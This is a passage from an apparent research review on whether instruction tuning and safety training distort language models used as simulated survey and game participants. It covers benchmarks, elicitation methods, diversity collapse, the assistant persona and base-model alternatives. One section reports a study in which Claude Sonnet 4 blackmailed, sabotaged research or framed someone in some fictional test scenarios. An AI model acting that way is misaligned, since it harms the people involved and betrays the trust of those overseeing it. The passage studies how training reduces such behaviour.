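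The effect of instruction tuning also depends on how much people disagree. Hu and colleagues sorted questions by response entropy, scaled so that 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means the answers are spread evenly over the options. Where people mostly agreed, the tuned models scored up to 40 points higher than their base versions. This advantage shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which the base models scored higher.

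With two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, so instruction tuning would start to do harm on such questions once the minority exceeds roughly a quarter of the group. Many questions that interest social scientists are more evenly divided than that.

The correlation between entropy and the gain from tuning is −0.942, but it is between averages over many questions of similar entropy. Entropy may predict the effect of tuning on a single question much less accurately.

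Hu and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the mode-seeking objective of preference training, which favours one good answer over reproducing the spread of human answers. That is plausible, but some of the pattern would appear even if base models had no information about people's opinions. A uniform guess is off by 0.45 when people divide 95/5 and by only 0.05 when they divide 55/45, so any model that spreads its probabilities evenly will score better as disagreement grows. Several base models did little better than a uniform guess. The average distance between predicted and human answers was 0.328 for the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 0.348 for the uniform guess. Its relative success on divisive questions may owe more to flat predictions than to accurate estimates of minority opinion.

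To separate the benefits of instruction tuning from its costs, Hu and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the intermediate step is the entropy of the model's own predictions. Tuning lowered that entropy by 0.11 on average, and a full unit of entropy was associated with 15.60 more points:

$$-0.11 \times 15.60 \approx -1.7$$

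The reported effect, using unrounded figures, is −1.74 points. The other effects of tuning together add 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72. The net gain is estimated with a statistical model, so it may differ from the simple average over the 13 pairs.

Hu and colleagues think the 6.46 points come mainly from better understanding of instructions and personas. But only the tuned models stated percentages, so that figure also includes any gain from that elicitation method.

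### Manipulators and conspiracy believers

SimBench includes questionnaires on Machiavellianism (the willingness to manipulate others) and belief in conspiracy theories. The five best models did extremely badly on both, often worse than a uniform guess. They did much better on ordinary opinion surveys. Their results on moral dilemmas and choices between lotteries fell in the middle.

Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment stops models from simulating views that conflict with what developers train them to express. Chat models' difficulty portraying deceitful characters in fiction is consistent with this. If they are right, a researcher who simulated the market for a dubious investment would underestimate how many people are willing to sell it and how many are inclined to believe in it.

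However, the same five models also did very badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, which has little to do with safety. GPT-4.1, one of the five, scored 61.9 at predicting answers to a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, well above its overall average of 34.55. All five are chat models, and without the same breakdown for their base versions, it's hard to tell whether alignment caused the failures or whether unusual beliefs are hard to predict.

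### One model with two opposite results

Qwen2.5-72B is a convenient test case because both teams evaluated its base version. On SimBench, instruction tuning raised its score from 13.34 to 27.61 and reduced its average error, measured as distance, from 0.283 to 0.237. On Psych-201, the average loss for instruction-tuned models of the same generation was 0.04. For this model, the conflict is therefore between a substantial gain and a very small loss, which is easier to explain than two large effects would be.

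The benchmarks differ in several ways at once:

| | Psych-201 | SimBench |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | One person's next response | Shares of a group |
| What the prompt contains | The whole session so far | One question and a description of the group |
| How base models answer | Token probabilities | Token probabilities |
| How aligned models answer | Token probabilities | Stated percentages |
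| What the score measures | Probability given to the real response | Distance between predicted and real shares |

The scoring rules probably matter least. If people divide 70/30, a model that predicts exactly that has an average loss of 0.61 on Psych-201, compared with 0.69 for a 50/50 prediction and 0.93 for a 95/5 prediction. The 95/5 prediction also scores worse than the 50/50 one on SimBench. Psych-201's rule penalizes extreme confidence more heavily, though. A 99.9/0.1 prediction would have a loss of 2.07, three times that of a 50/50 prediction, while its SimBench score would fall only to about −50. This could enlarge the loss on Psych-201, but it can't explain why the same model would be overconfident on one benchmark and fairly accurate on the other.

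Lower numerical precision is also unlikely to explain the base models' weak results on SimBench. Hu and colleagues ran those models with rounded weights to save memory. When they tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, rounding changed the average distance by 0.01 or less.

### Token probabilities and stated percentages

Researchers have tested the elicitation method more directly than any other difference between the benchmarks. Hu and colleagues evaluated several instruction-tuned models using both stated percentages and token probabilities. Every model scored far higher with stated percentages, and token probabilities often gave scores far below zero. Base models did reasonably well with token probabilities. If Hu and colleagues had used token probabilities throughout, as Binz and colleagues did, base models would probably have outscored instruction-tuned models on SimBench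 too.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show how wide the gap between the two methods can be. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 runs. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

A higher sampling temperature could not fix this. In some tasks, the log-probability of the model's most likely answer was more than 14 above that of the next. A 70/30 split requires a difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, so the temperature would have to be at least $14/0.85 \approx 16.5$, but the highest setting available was 2.

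The same problem arose with real opinions. On 100 questions from American surveys, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer as each of 100 personas and added up the answers. The average distance from the real distribution was 0.46. Asking GPT-4o once for the percentages, without personas, reduced it to 0.22. Personas copied from people who had actually answered each question did no better than the original personas, with a distance of 0.48. When Jang and colleagues asked the same persona the same question 50 times, the answer never changed in 57% of cases.

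Even on the 25 questions for which GPT-4o's stated percentages were worst, they were closer to the real distribution than the personas' answers were (0.34 compared with 0.49). This suggests that the advantage of stated percentages is not limited to questions on which the model estimates public opinion well.

Jang and colleagues also compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on tasks with a known target distribution. When each model had to produce one answer at a time, the average distance from the target was greater after tuning in every case:

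| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

So an aligned model can accurately describe how a group divides and still fail to reproduce that division when it answers as one member at a time. This explains much of the conflict between the benchmarks, because Psych-201 tests the probabilities behind single answers, while aligned models can describe the group in SimBench. However, these base models were small, and the comparison with their tuned versions covers only single answers.

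Elicitation cannot be the whole explanation, because Shapira and colleagues used token probabilities for both aligned and base models and still found that the aligned models better predicted people's choices between lotteries. Post-training seems to do more than make models overconfident. Overconfidence alone raises the probability of a model's top answer without changing which answer that is, so accuracy should stay the same. But Binz and colleagues found that accuracy also fell in experiments with a fixed set of options, so post-training had changed which response the models ranked first.

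Binz and colleagues did not ask aligned models to state percentages for Psych-201. Doing so would show whether these models still have the knowledge behind the accuracy they lost. Hu and colleagues did not ask base models to state percentages for SimBench. That test would separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of the elicitation method, though many base models might not follow the request.

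### One person or a whole group

Predicting individuals and predicting groups have the same solution when a model knows nothing about the participant. If 70% of people accept an offer, the best forecast for an unknown person is a 70% chance of acceptance. The tasks differ only once the model has learnt something about the person. This is a reason to doubt that base models are simply better at predicting individuals and aligned models at predicting groups.

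If the difference between individuals and groups explained the conflict, chat models should have done relatively better with groups. In Huang and colleagues' rankings, however, several leading chat models placed higher for individuals than for groups. Two did well at both. Claude Opus 5 ranked first for individuals and third for groups, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second for individuals and first for groups.

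This is only a partial test, because the comparison included no general-purpose base models. Huang and colleagues also built each group's results from one prediction per person instead of asking the models for percentages. The loss of variety that Jang and colleagues describe may therefore have lowered the chat models' results for groups. The way the models were asked for predictions could explain both the chat models' relative weakness with groups on one benchmark and their strength on the other.

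### Long transcripts and single questions

The benchmarks also differ in how much text they give the model. Hu and colleagues included only standalone questions, while a session in Psych-201 can contain a long series of choices and results. Long histories may favour base models here, as they seemed to in Shapira and colleagues' bargaining games.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) supports this explanation. Base models were very good at adjusting their predictions to examples in the prompt, but instruction-tuned models struggled to do so. In all ten comparisons with Gemma and Qwen models, the predicted probabilities also matched real frequencies less well after instruction tuning.

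But neither study tests the explanation on the two benchmarks themselves. Binz and colleagues could test it with their existing data by comparing the loss on a participant's first response with the loss on later ones. If long histories are the problem, the loss should be small at first and grow over the session.

The trade-off by response entropy might also contribute. Base models should do well on Psych-201 if most of its tasks produce varied responses, but the results by domain do not show whether this explains the scores. Psycholinguistics shows a large loss, but it includes both the word test, where most people should agree, and free word association, where they differ widely. Scores sorted by the entropy of the human responses would be more informative.

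The cleanest test would use the same questions for both tasks. Both benchmarks include data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should spare. Researchers could give base and aligned versions of Qwen2.5-72B the same dilemmas, with and without a participant's earlier decisions, and collect both token probabilities and stated percentages. If the aligned version does worse than the base version on token probabilities but better on stated percentages, the method of eliciting answers is the main cause of the opposite results. If it does worse only when the prompt includes earlier decisions, the length of the transcript matters more.

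## Which part of training causes the changes

Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, please raters, reason its way to correct answers and refuse dangerous requests. Most studies of simulated participants compare models that differ in several of these respects, so they can show that post-training changed a model's choices but not which part of it caused the change.

| Study | What differs between the compared models | What could explain a difference |
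|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | All of post-training | Any part of post-training |
| Binz and colleagues | All of post-training | Any part of post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | All of post-training, and the elicitation method | Post-training, elicitation or both |
| Lyman and colleagues | All of post-training, and some of the prompts | Post-training, prompts or both |
| Rivera and colleagues | All of post-training, and how much history fitted into the prompt | Post-training, missing history or both |
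| Ouyang and colleagues | A few dozen extra examples of harmless, helpful or honest answers | The examples, or further training of any kind |
| Kumar and colleagues | The content of two similar sets of documents | The content, which was not safety training |
| Yi and colleagues; Payne | Developer, size, training data and more | Almost anything |

Only Ouyang and colleagues varied safety examples separately from other training data, but they had no control model trained on the same amount of neutral text. Kumar and colleagues had a good control, but their documents were about users' motives. No study seems to have both varied safety examples separately and included a good control, so there is no sound estimate of how much distortion comes from refusal training. Indirect evidence suggests that much of the lost variety, at least, has other causes.

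### Olmo and Tülu, stage by stage

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved after each stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses checkpoints of Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters whose training data are also public. Its developers trained the same base model in three ways. The Think version writes out its reasoning before answering, while the Instruct version answers directly. For the RL-Zero versions, the developers skipped supervised tuning (training on example answers) and preference training, and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, mostly on answers that a program can check.

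Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from maths problems to stories and contested questions about values. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much the 16 answers differed in meaning using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts mean similar things. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

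| Version | Supervised tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety in supervised tuning, where its 2.3 million examples came from just two other models. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources and lost more than Think did in preference training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data matters as well as the method. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's supervised tuning started from the tuned Think model instead of the base, so its −38 is a partial recovery from Think's −62. Still, training on the output of two models could narrow a model's answers even if neither of them ever refused a request.

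The loss was especially large on contested questions. In PRISM, a collection of conversations about values, Think lost 78% of its variety, which could be a problem for simulating opinion surveys.

Reinforcement learning had little effect on average, although it can narrow answers sharply when one solution earns the reward. On school maths problems, that stage alone reduced the variety of Instruct's answers by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's variety. This may help explain why reasoning models had the largest average loss on Psych-201. But models like Think first learn from other models' written reasoning, and that earlier stage may cause most of the loss. Binz and colleagues could check this by scoring the RL-Zero checkpoints on their benchmark.

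Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among the correct answers only. 38% of the loss remained in a programming task, and 83% remained in a test of following precise instructions. Removing mistakes improves an assistant but may make a simulated participant less realistic, because people make mistakes.

These figures describe written answers, not economic choices. Sixteen responders could all accept an offer for different reasons, or split evenly between accepting and refusing in nearly identical words. The embedding measure is also rough. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people rated how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning, and embedding similarity correlated with their ratings at only 0.42. That study used a different embedding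 model, but other models may well have the same weakness.

Qiu and colleagues mainly asked whether different models resemble each other. In November 2026, they compared the answers of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another series of public checkpoints, after each stage. The distance in meaning between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after supervised tuning to 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Over the same stages, the models became less alike in how they opened and closed their answers. If preference training generally has this effect, mixing several chat models in one simulated population would add less variety of opinion than their different styles suggest. But AI2 developed both models, so similar training data may explain some of the convergence.

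Post-training can also make a model more human-like. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open models which of two things is more like a third, using everyday concepts like lions, banjos and cars. From each model's 35,000 answers, they built a map that places similar things close together, and compared it with a map based on 4.7 million human judgments. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a human-like map. In the few model families with public checkpoints, supervised tuning and preference training both improved the match, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers made little difference.

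Base models may have done worse partly because the prompt told them to reply with only the item's name. The evidence is also correlational. Of all these measures, this one is the furthest from economic choice, since comparing a lion with a banjo involves no money, opponent or conflict of interest. Still, the findings make it unlikely that post-training damages everything a model has learnt about how people think.

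### Overconfidence, chat format and forgetting

Perhaps post-training only makes a model more confident in answers it already favoured. In that case, a higher sampling temperature should undo the distortion. A temperature of $T$ changes the odds between two answers to

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

Suppose a base model accepts a low offer 55% of the time and its aligned version accepts it 90% of the time. A sampling temperature of about 11 would bring the aligned version back to 55%. But if the aligned version accepts only 30% of the time, no temperature can raise the rate to 55%, because a higher temperature moves it toward 50% but never past it.

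Both situations seem to occur. Flattening GPT-4's probabilities halved its error on survey questions, so overconfidence explains much of that error. But it can hardly explain why the aligned version of Llama-3-70B made bargaining predictions that ran opposite to people's choices, or the lower accuracy that Binz and colleagues found.

Chat formatting explains at most part of the gap. Base models still won about five comparisons to one in Shapira and colleagues' games when both models received the same format. Karouzos and colleagues tested the related idea that writing out reasoning limits a model to one kind of answer. They made Think skip this step by giving it an empty reasoning section. Its accuracy fell sharply on hard problems, but its answers became no more varied. Training had narrowed the model itself, so changing the format could not restore the variety.

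Forgetting is harder to rule out as a cause, because further training can overwrite some of what a model knew, whatever the training is about. Ouyang and colleagues' Mistral model lost most of its ability to recognise sentiment after training on fewer than 200 examples. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports that supervised tuning and preference training improve a model on material like its training data but make it less robust on other material. A transcript of two people haggling is probably quite unlike most of that data.

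Aligned models still have some knowledge of how people differ. When GPT-4o stated what percentage of people would give each answer, it came much closer to real survey results than when it answered as individual personas. For games, nobody has asked aligned models to state percentages on the same scale, so lost knowledge may play a larger part there.

### Where the assistant character appears

Another possibility is that post-training gives a model one character, a helpful assistant, which persists whatever persona the prompt assigns. This would explain why simulated customers are so polite and why so many models split money evenly.

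In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions as itself and in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a teenager and a ghost. While a model writes, its internal state is a list of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions in which the averages differed most.

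In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober professionals, such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues then defined the assistant axis as the direction

$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

where $\bar h_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself and $\bar h_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the roles it fully adopted.

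To test whether this direction affects behaviour, they added or subtracted some of $v$ while the model was writing. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on a role completely. A Qwen model told to be an economist still described itself as Alibaba's language model, but after the push it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. A persona prompt may therefore leave much of the assistant in place. In Gemma and Llama, the roles least like the assistant included the zealot and the narcissist, which fits the trouble chat models have playing egoists.

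The axis seems to predate post-training. Lu and colleagues took it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and applied it to the base versions. When they pushed a base model towards the assistant end, its completions of "My job is to" more often described the work of a therapist or consultant and less often described a religious purpose. Post-training appears to select and strengthen a type of helpful person already present in the training text, then add features such as being an AI.

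The assistant character is less fixed than the explanation requires. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when users asked for help with code, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional troubles or the model's own nature. The latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. A simulated participant might therefore act more like an assistant when it reads a table of payoffs than when another player confides in it or insults it. The "assistant" also differs between models. In the trust game, it was generous in GPT-4o and selfish in o3-mini.

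Lu and colleagues ran no economic games. Researchers could have a model play the ultimatum game while pushing it away from the assistant end, and see whether its choices move closer to people's. But pushing models towards the assistant end also made their answers less harmful, so helpfulness and harmlessness seem to overlap along this direction. Even a clear result would therefore leave some doubt about the role of safety training.

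### How far alignment training carries over

Refusal training can change how a model plays a lottery only if its effects carry over from dangerous requests to very different situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on when the effects of alignment training carry over in this way.

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model did something of this kind 22% of the time. The researchers then trained copies of it on different material.

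| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In the advice examples, the user had the dilemma and the AI only gave an opinion, so these examples looked least like the test. Training on them worked as well as 28 times as much training on near-copies of the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit than the models trained on near-copies. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should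 behave).

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right generalizes better than showing it the right action. They also found that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had another name. So some of the training's effect seems tied to the character called Claude, and a persona prompt with a new name might weaken it.

Lindsey (2026), however, states that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey wrote this in *Interpretability team priorities update*, for another Anthropic team, in December 2026. It is compatible with the account by Kutasov and colleagues, because most of the training they tried first did generalize poorly.

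Safety training may distort simulations less if it generalizes poorly. A model that has learnt only to decline certain requests may play the ultimatum game much as it did before, but one that has learnt principles of fairness and honesty is more likely to apply them to a low offer or a bluff. If so, the most successful safety training could also cause the most distortion. This is a guess, because every test that Kutasov and colleagues describe concerns ethics or Claude's values, while a choice between two lotteries has no ethical content.

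The same safety examples may also affect two models differently. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values, then gave them identical alignment training. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values.

### An experiment to separate refusals from the rest

A decisive experiment would start from one base model and one set of instruction-tuning examples with every refusal removed. Olmo 3 is a natural choice, since its training data are public. Researchers would then train three versions and compare them with the base:

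| Version | Training |
|---|---|
| A | None beyond the base model |
| B | Instruction examples only |
| C | Instruction examples plus neutral examples |
| D | Instruction examples plus refusal examples |

The neutral and refusal examples should match in number, length and source, so that they differ only in content. In both versions, the researchers should shuffle them into the instruction examples, because what a model learns last may have more influence. If $m_A$ is the share of offers that version A accepts, and so on, the total change from A to D splits into three parts:

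$$m_D - m_A = \underbrace{(m_B - m_A)}_{\text{instructions}} + \underbrace{(m_C - m_B)}_{\text{more training}} + \underbrace{(m_D - m_C)}_{\text{refusals}}$$

Suppose versions A, B, C and D accept a low offer 52%, 68%, 71% and 80% of the time. The total change is 28 points, of which 16 come from learning to follow instructions, 3 from extra training and 9 from refusal training. Without version C, the researchers would compare D with B and attribute 12 points to refusal training, a third more than the correct 9.

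The 9-point change would take the model further from a human acceptance rate of 60% but closer to one of 85%, so judging whether it is a distortion requires human data. All four versions should play games for which good human data exist, preferably from people playing against people. These should include the dictator, trust and ultimatum games, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and choices between lotteries. The versions should also answer some survey questions about disliked groups.

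Each version should play the games and predict what people did. The researchers should collect token probabilities, sampled answers and stated percentages, in plain text and in chat format, and compare the spread of choices as well as the average. They should also confirm that D declines unsafe requests more often than C does, because otherwise a finding of no effect could mean that the refusal training had failed.

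The number of training runs matters more than the number of answers. Even ten thousand answers from one copy of D would reveal little about refusal training, because another run on the same data might turn out differently. Training each version several times would show how much results vary by chance. At least one larger model is also needed, because instruction tuning hurt most small models on SimBench but helped the large ones.

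Two additions would test the other explanations. The researchers could train a fifth version on refusals that explain their reasons, to see whether principles generalize more widely than bare refusals do. They could also repeat the comparison after preference training, once with ordinary preference pairs and once with some of those pairs replaced by ones in which the preferred answer is a refusal.

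If refusal training has only narrow effects, C and D should differ on the questions about disliked groups but behave alike in the lotteries and the ultimatum game. A difference in the lotteries would be the clearest sign of a wider effect, because neither option in a lottery is unsafe or unkind.

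## Alternatives to an off-the-shelf chat model

Researchers who need simulated participants have four options that they can use before anyone knows which part of training distorts the simulations. They can use a base model, combine a base model with an aligned one, train a model on human behaviour, or keep the chat model and fit its instructions to human data. Each approach has improved simulations in at least one kind of test, but the tests differ too much to rank the four.

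### A base model bound to one person

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that a base model is already a model of many different people. Its training text comes from countless authors, so to predict the next reply in a conversation it has to allow for many possible speakers. If $u$ is the reply, $c$ the conversation so far and $z$ the speaker's character and state of mind, then

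$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\; p(z \mid c)\; dz$$

In effect, the model infers who is speaking and then predicts what that speaker would say. When the context contains little information about the speaker, many speakers remain possible and the replies vary widely. Adding more text from one person narrows the distribution over speakers, $p(z \mid c)$. Kang and colleagues call this binding. Earlier work did this by giving base models long life stories, while this study uses samples of the person's own dialogue. On this account, post-training makes the speaker much the same whatever the context.

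A short list of traits binds a model poorly to one person because the list fits too many people. This may be why descriptions of participants added almost nothing on Psych-201. Two runs with the same list can produce people with different jobs and opinions. Kang and colleagues recommend binding the model to a person first, then asking that simulated person for demographic details.

The study compared base and aligned versions of open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters on five collections of English conversations: Reddit threads, two sets of people's chats with AI assistants (WildChat and LMSYS), requests for tourist information (MultiWOZ), and trip-planning conversations (DialOp). At each point where a real person had replied, each model generated eight replies. The study lists seven pairs of models and gives full results for six.

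The likelihood results are given as perplexity, where a score of 10 means that the model was as uncertain about each token a person wrote as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. The base version had lower perplexity in all six pairs on all five collections. On Reddit, post-training raised perplexity from 10.7 to 13.4 for Mistral-Small-24B, from 12.9 to 32.2 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 13.3 to 86.0 for Qwen3-14B. The 86.0 may be inflated, because the post-trained Qwen3 normally writes out its reasoning before it replies. The conversations are public, so some may have been in the models' pretraining data, which would favour the base versions if post-training makes memorised text harder to retrieve.

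To measure diversity, Kang and colleagues estimated how many of a model's eight replies were effectively distinct in meaning. On Reddit, the figure was 6.2 for the base version of Mistral-Small-24B and 5.1 for the aligned version. For Qwen3-14B, it was 6.3 for the base version and 3.3 for the aligned one. Base versions again scored higher in every comparison. But each conversation contains only one human reply, so it is unknown how much eight people's replies would have differed. On four of the five collections, the base models assigned lower probability to their own replies than to people's, which may mean that their replies vary too much.

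In the trip-planning data, each participant had a private list of wishes, such as outdoor seating. When the other player opened one conversation by asking how they were, the person and the base model both replied that they were fine. The aligned model added that it wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, aligned models mentioned 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. The gap is probably smaller than these counts imply, because aligned models copied the wording of the list, which made their wishes easier for the annotating model to detect.

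Lyman and colleagues found rambling and misread personas when they used base models in surveys. Kang and colleagues report that base models also sometimes go off topic, lose track of what the speaker wants over a long conversation, and produce harmful text. A base model simulating a person with little schooling also makes fewer mistakes than that person would, because its training data includes Wikipedia.

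For economics, the larger gap is between what people say and what they do. The training text records what people say they did or intend to do, and people often don't carry out their intentions. Kang and colleagues therefore suggest moving the simulated clock forward and asking what the person has just done, instead of what she will do. They did not test this, and none of their conversations involves an economic game. They also did not compare samples of a person's own dialogue with samples of a stranger's, which would show how much the binding contributes.

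### A base model that writes and an aligned model that selects

The same study proposes tandem models to keep base models on topic. The base model writes several candidate replies, and an aligned model reads the conversation and selects one. The aligned model must copy its choice word for word, so it cannot rewrite the reply in an assistant's style. In one variant, the aligned model first plans the simulated person's beliefs, desires and intentions, then scores the candidates against that plan. In the other, it checks the candidates in order against a list of criteria and takes the first that passes.

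The table compares the pairing of Mistral-Small-24B as the writer and Qwen3-14B as the selector to the base and aligned versions of Mistral on their own. Variety is the effective number of distinct replies out of eight. Overlap measures how closely a model's replies as a whole resemble people's, and 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable.

| Conversations | Variety: base | Tandem | Aligned | Overlap: base | Tandem | Aligned |
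|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reddit | 6.20 | 5.44 | 5.08 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| WildChat | 5.98 | 5.06 | 5.54 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| LMSYS | 6.21 | 5.27 | 5.34 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| MultiWOZ | 5.07 | 3.95 | 3.86 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| DialOp | 6.42 | 5.79 | 4.85 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The tandem's clearest success was on MultiWOZ, where its replies overlapped with people's much more than the base model's did. It also came closest to the order in which people make conversational moves, such as stating a need, asking a question and saying thanks. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, sequences of three moves scored 0.28 for the tandem, 0.33 for the base model and 0.35 for the aligned one. But the gain depends on which models one combines. With the base version of Qwen3-14B as the writer, the tandem's overlap on MultiWOZ was only 0.40, compared with 0.71 for that base model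 alone.

Kang and colleagues write that tandems achieve the best overall accuracy and diversity, yet the base model alone gave more varied replies on all five collections. The selector removed between 10% and 22% of the variety, and on the two sets of chats with AI assistants, the tandem's replies varied less than the aligned Mistral's. Some of this loss is expected, because the selector is meant to drop off-topic replies, which reduces variety. The measure of variety can't distinguish an off-topic reply from a rude one, so it doesn't show whether the selector reintroduces the assistant's preferences.

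It easily could. Copying a reply word for word protects its style but not the choice it expresses. Suppose that a base model accepts a low offer in 55% of its replies and writes eight candidates, and that the selector takes an acceptance whenever there is one. The tandem then accepts with probability

$$1 - 0.45^8 \approx 99.8\%$$

More candidates would make the bias worse. If the selector only discarded off-topic replies and then chose at random, the rate would stay near 55%, as long as acceptances and refusals were equally likely to be off topic. The variant that takes the first acceptable candidate comes closer to this, if its criteria do not favour polite answers.

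Kang and colleagues are working on a related idea for simulated people who know too much. The selector would estimate how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, and let through a reply containing that fact with the same probability. This method might also keep hostile or selfish replies at a realistic rate, but someone would have to supply that rate, most reliably from human data. Until then, a researcher can at least compare how often the base model's candidate replies accept an offer with how often the selected replies do.

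### Training on human behaviour

A model can also be trained further to imitate people instead of assisting them. The best-known example is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that researchers fine-tuned on about 10 million choices from psychology experiments. These choices come from Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201. The researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, which takes little compute. *Centaur* (2024) reports that the adapter, code and training data are public.

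Binz and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.28 for Centaur on Psych-201 tasks it was not trained on. The standard error was 0.10, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. On the same scale, instruction tuning causes a loss of 0.11.

Centaur compares less favourably on SimBench, where Hu and colleagues gave it a score of 8.54. That is better than its Llama base model's score but about half the 16.56 of the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning helped most where people largely agree, while Centaur kept more of the base model's ability to predict divided opinion. A method that combined the two kinds of training might do better than either, but Hu and colleagues did not build one.

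The Psych-201 tasks that were new to Centaur still resemble its training data, since both are transcripts of psychology experiments. SimBench's standalone questions about whole groups are less like that data. The instruction-tuned Llama also stated percentages, which training on individual choices does not teach a model to do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues more generally that anyone judging a fine-tuned model's performance needs to examine its training data closely.

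In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a much wider range of behaviour as training data. Their collection combines 62 public datasets containing 21.4 million interactions, including online arguments, role-play, survey answers and chats with AI. Many of these sources have no information about the speakers, so the researchers used a language model to write a description of each speaker's role and goals from the first 60% of the conversation.

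They began with midtraining, in which a Qwen3 model learned to predict the human side of these interactions. They then post-trained for simulation, using reinforcement learning to train a separate expert for each of 23 test tasks. The experts wrote answers, and a single model learned from the best answers. The table shows average scores out of 100 on the 23 tasks.

| Starting model | No extra training | Midtraining only | Post-training only | Both |
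|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 47.8 | 39.4 | 60.5 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 26.9 | 41.1 | 63.8 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned | 48.3 | 43.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |

Post-training gave by far the largest gains. It brought a model with 8 billion parameters level with the much larger GPT-5.5 (65.2), Gemini 3.1 Pro (64.8) and Claude Opus 4.7 (65.5). Adding midtraining to post-training raised scores by at most two points, and midtraining alone lowered two of the three scores. Starting from the instruction-tuned model worked slightly better than starting from the base model, so earlier training as an assistant did not hurt performance on these tasks.

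The table doesn't fully isolate the effect of the starting model. The experts all began as instruction-tuned models by default, so even the version built on the base model learned from instruction-tuned models' answers. The index also seems to measure more than realism. The untrained 4B base model scored far above the 8B one, perhaps because the scores partly depend on whether a model answers in the required format. Training also used examples from most of the benchmarks in the index, and the same language models as judges.

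The team's earlier test with airline and shop customers is therefore more informative, because none of the training covered such conversations. The final 8B model scored 93.2 out of 100 for reacting to the service agent as people do, compared with 93.5 for real people measured against one another. The version that started from the instruction-tuned model scored 83.6. On the overall index of realism, the final model scored 75.4, while the instruction-tuned version and the off-the-shelf chat model both scored 71.4. Starting from a base model did help on this unfamiliar task, at both 8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

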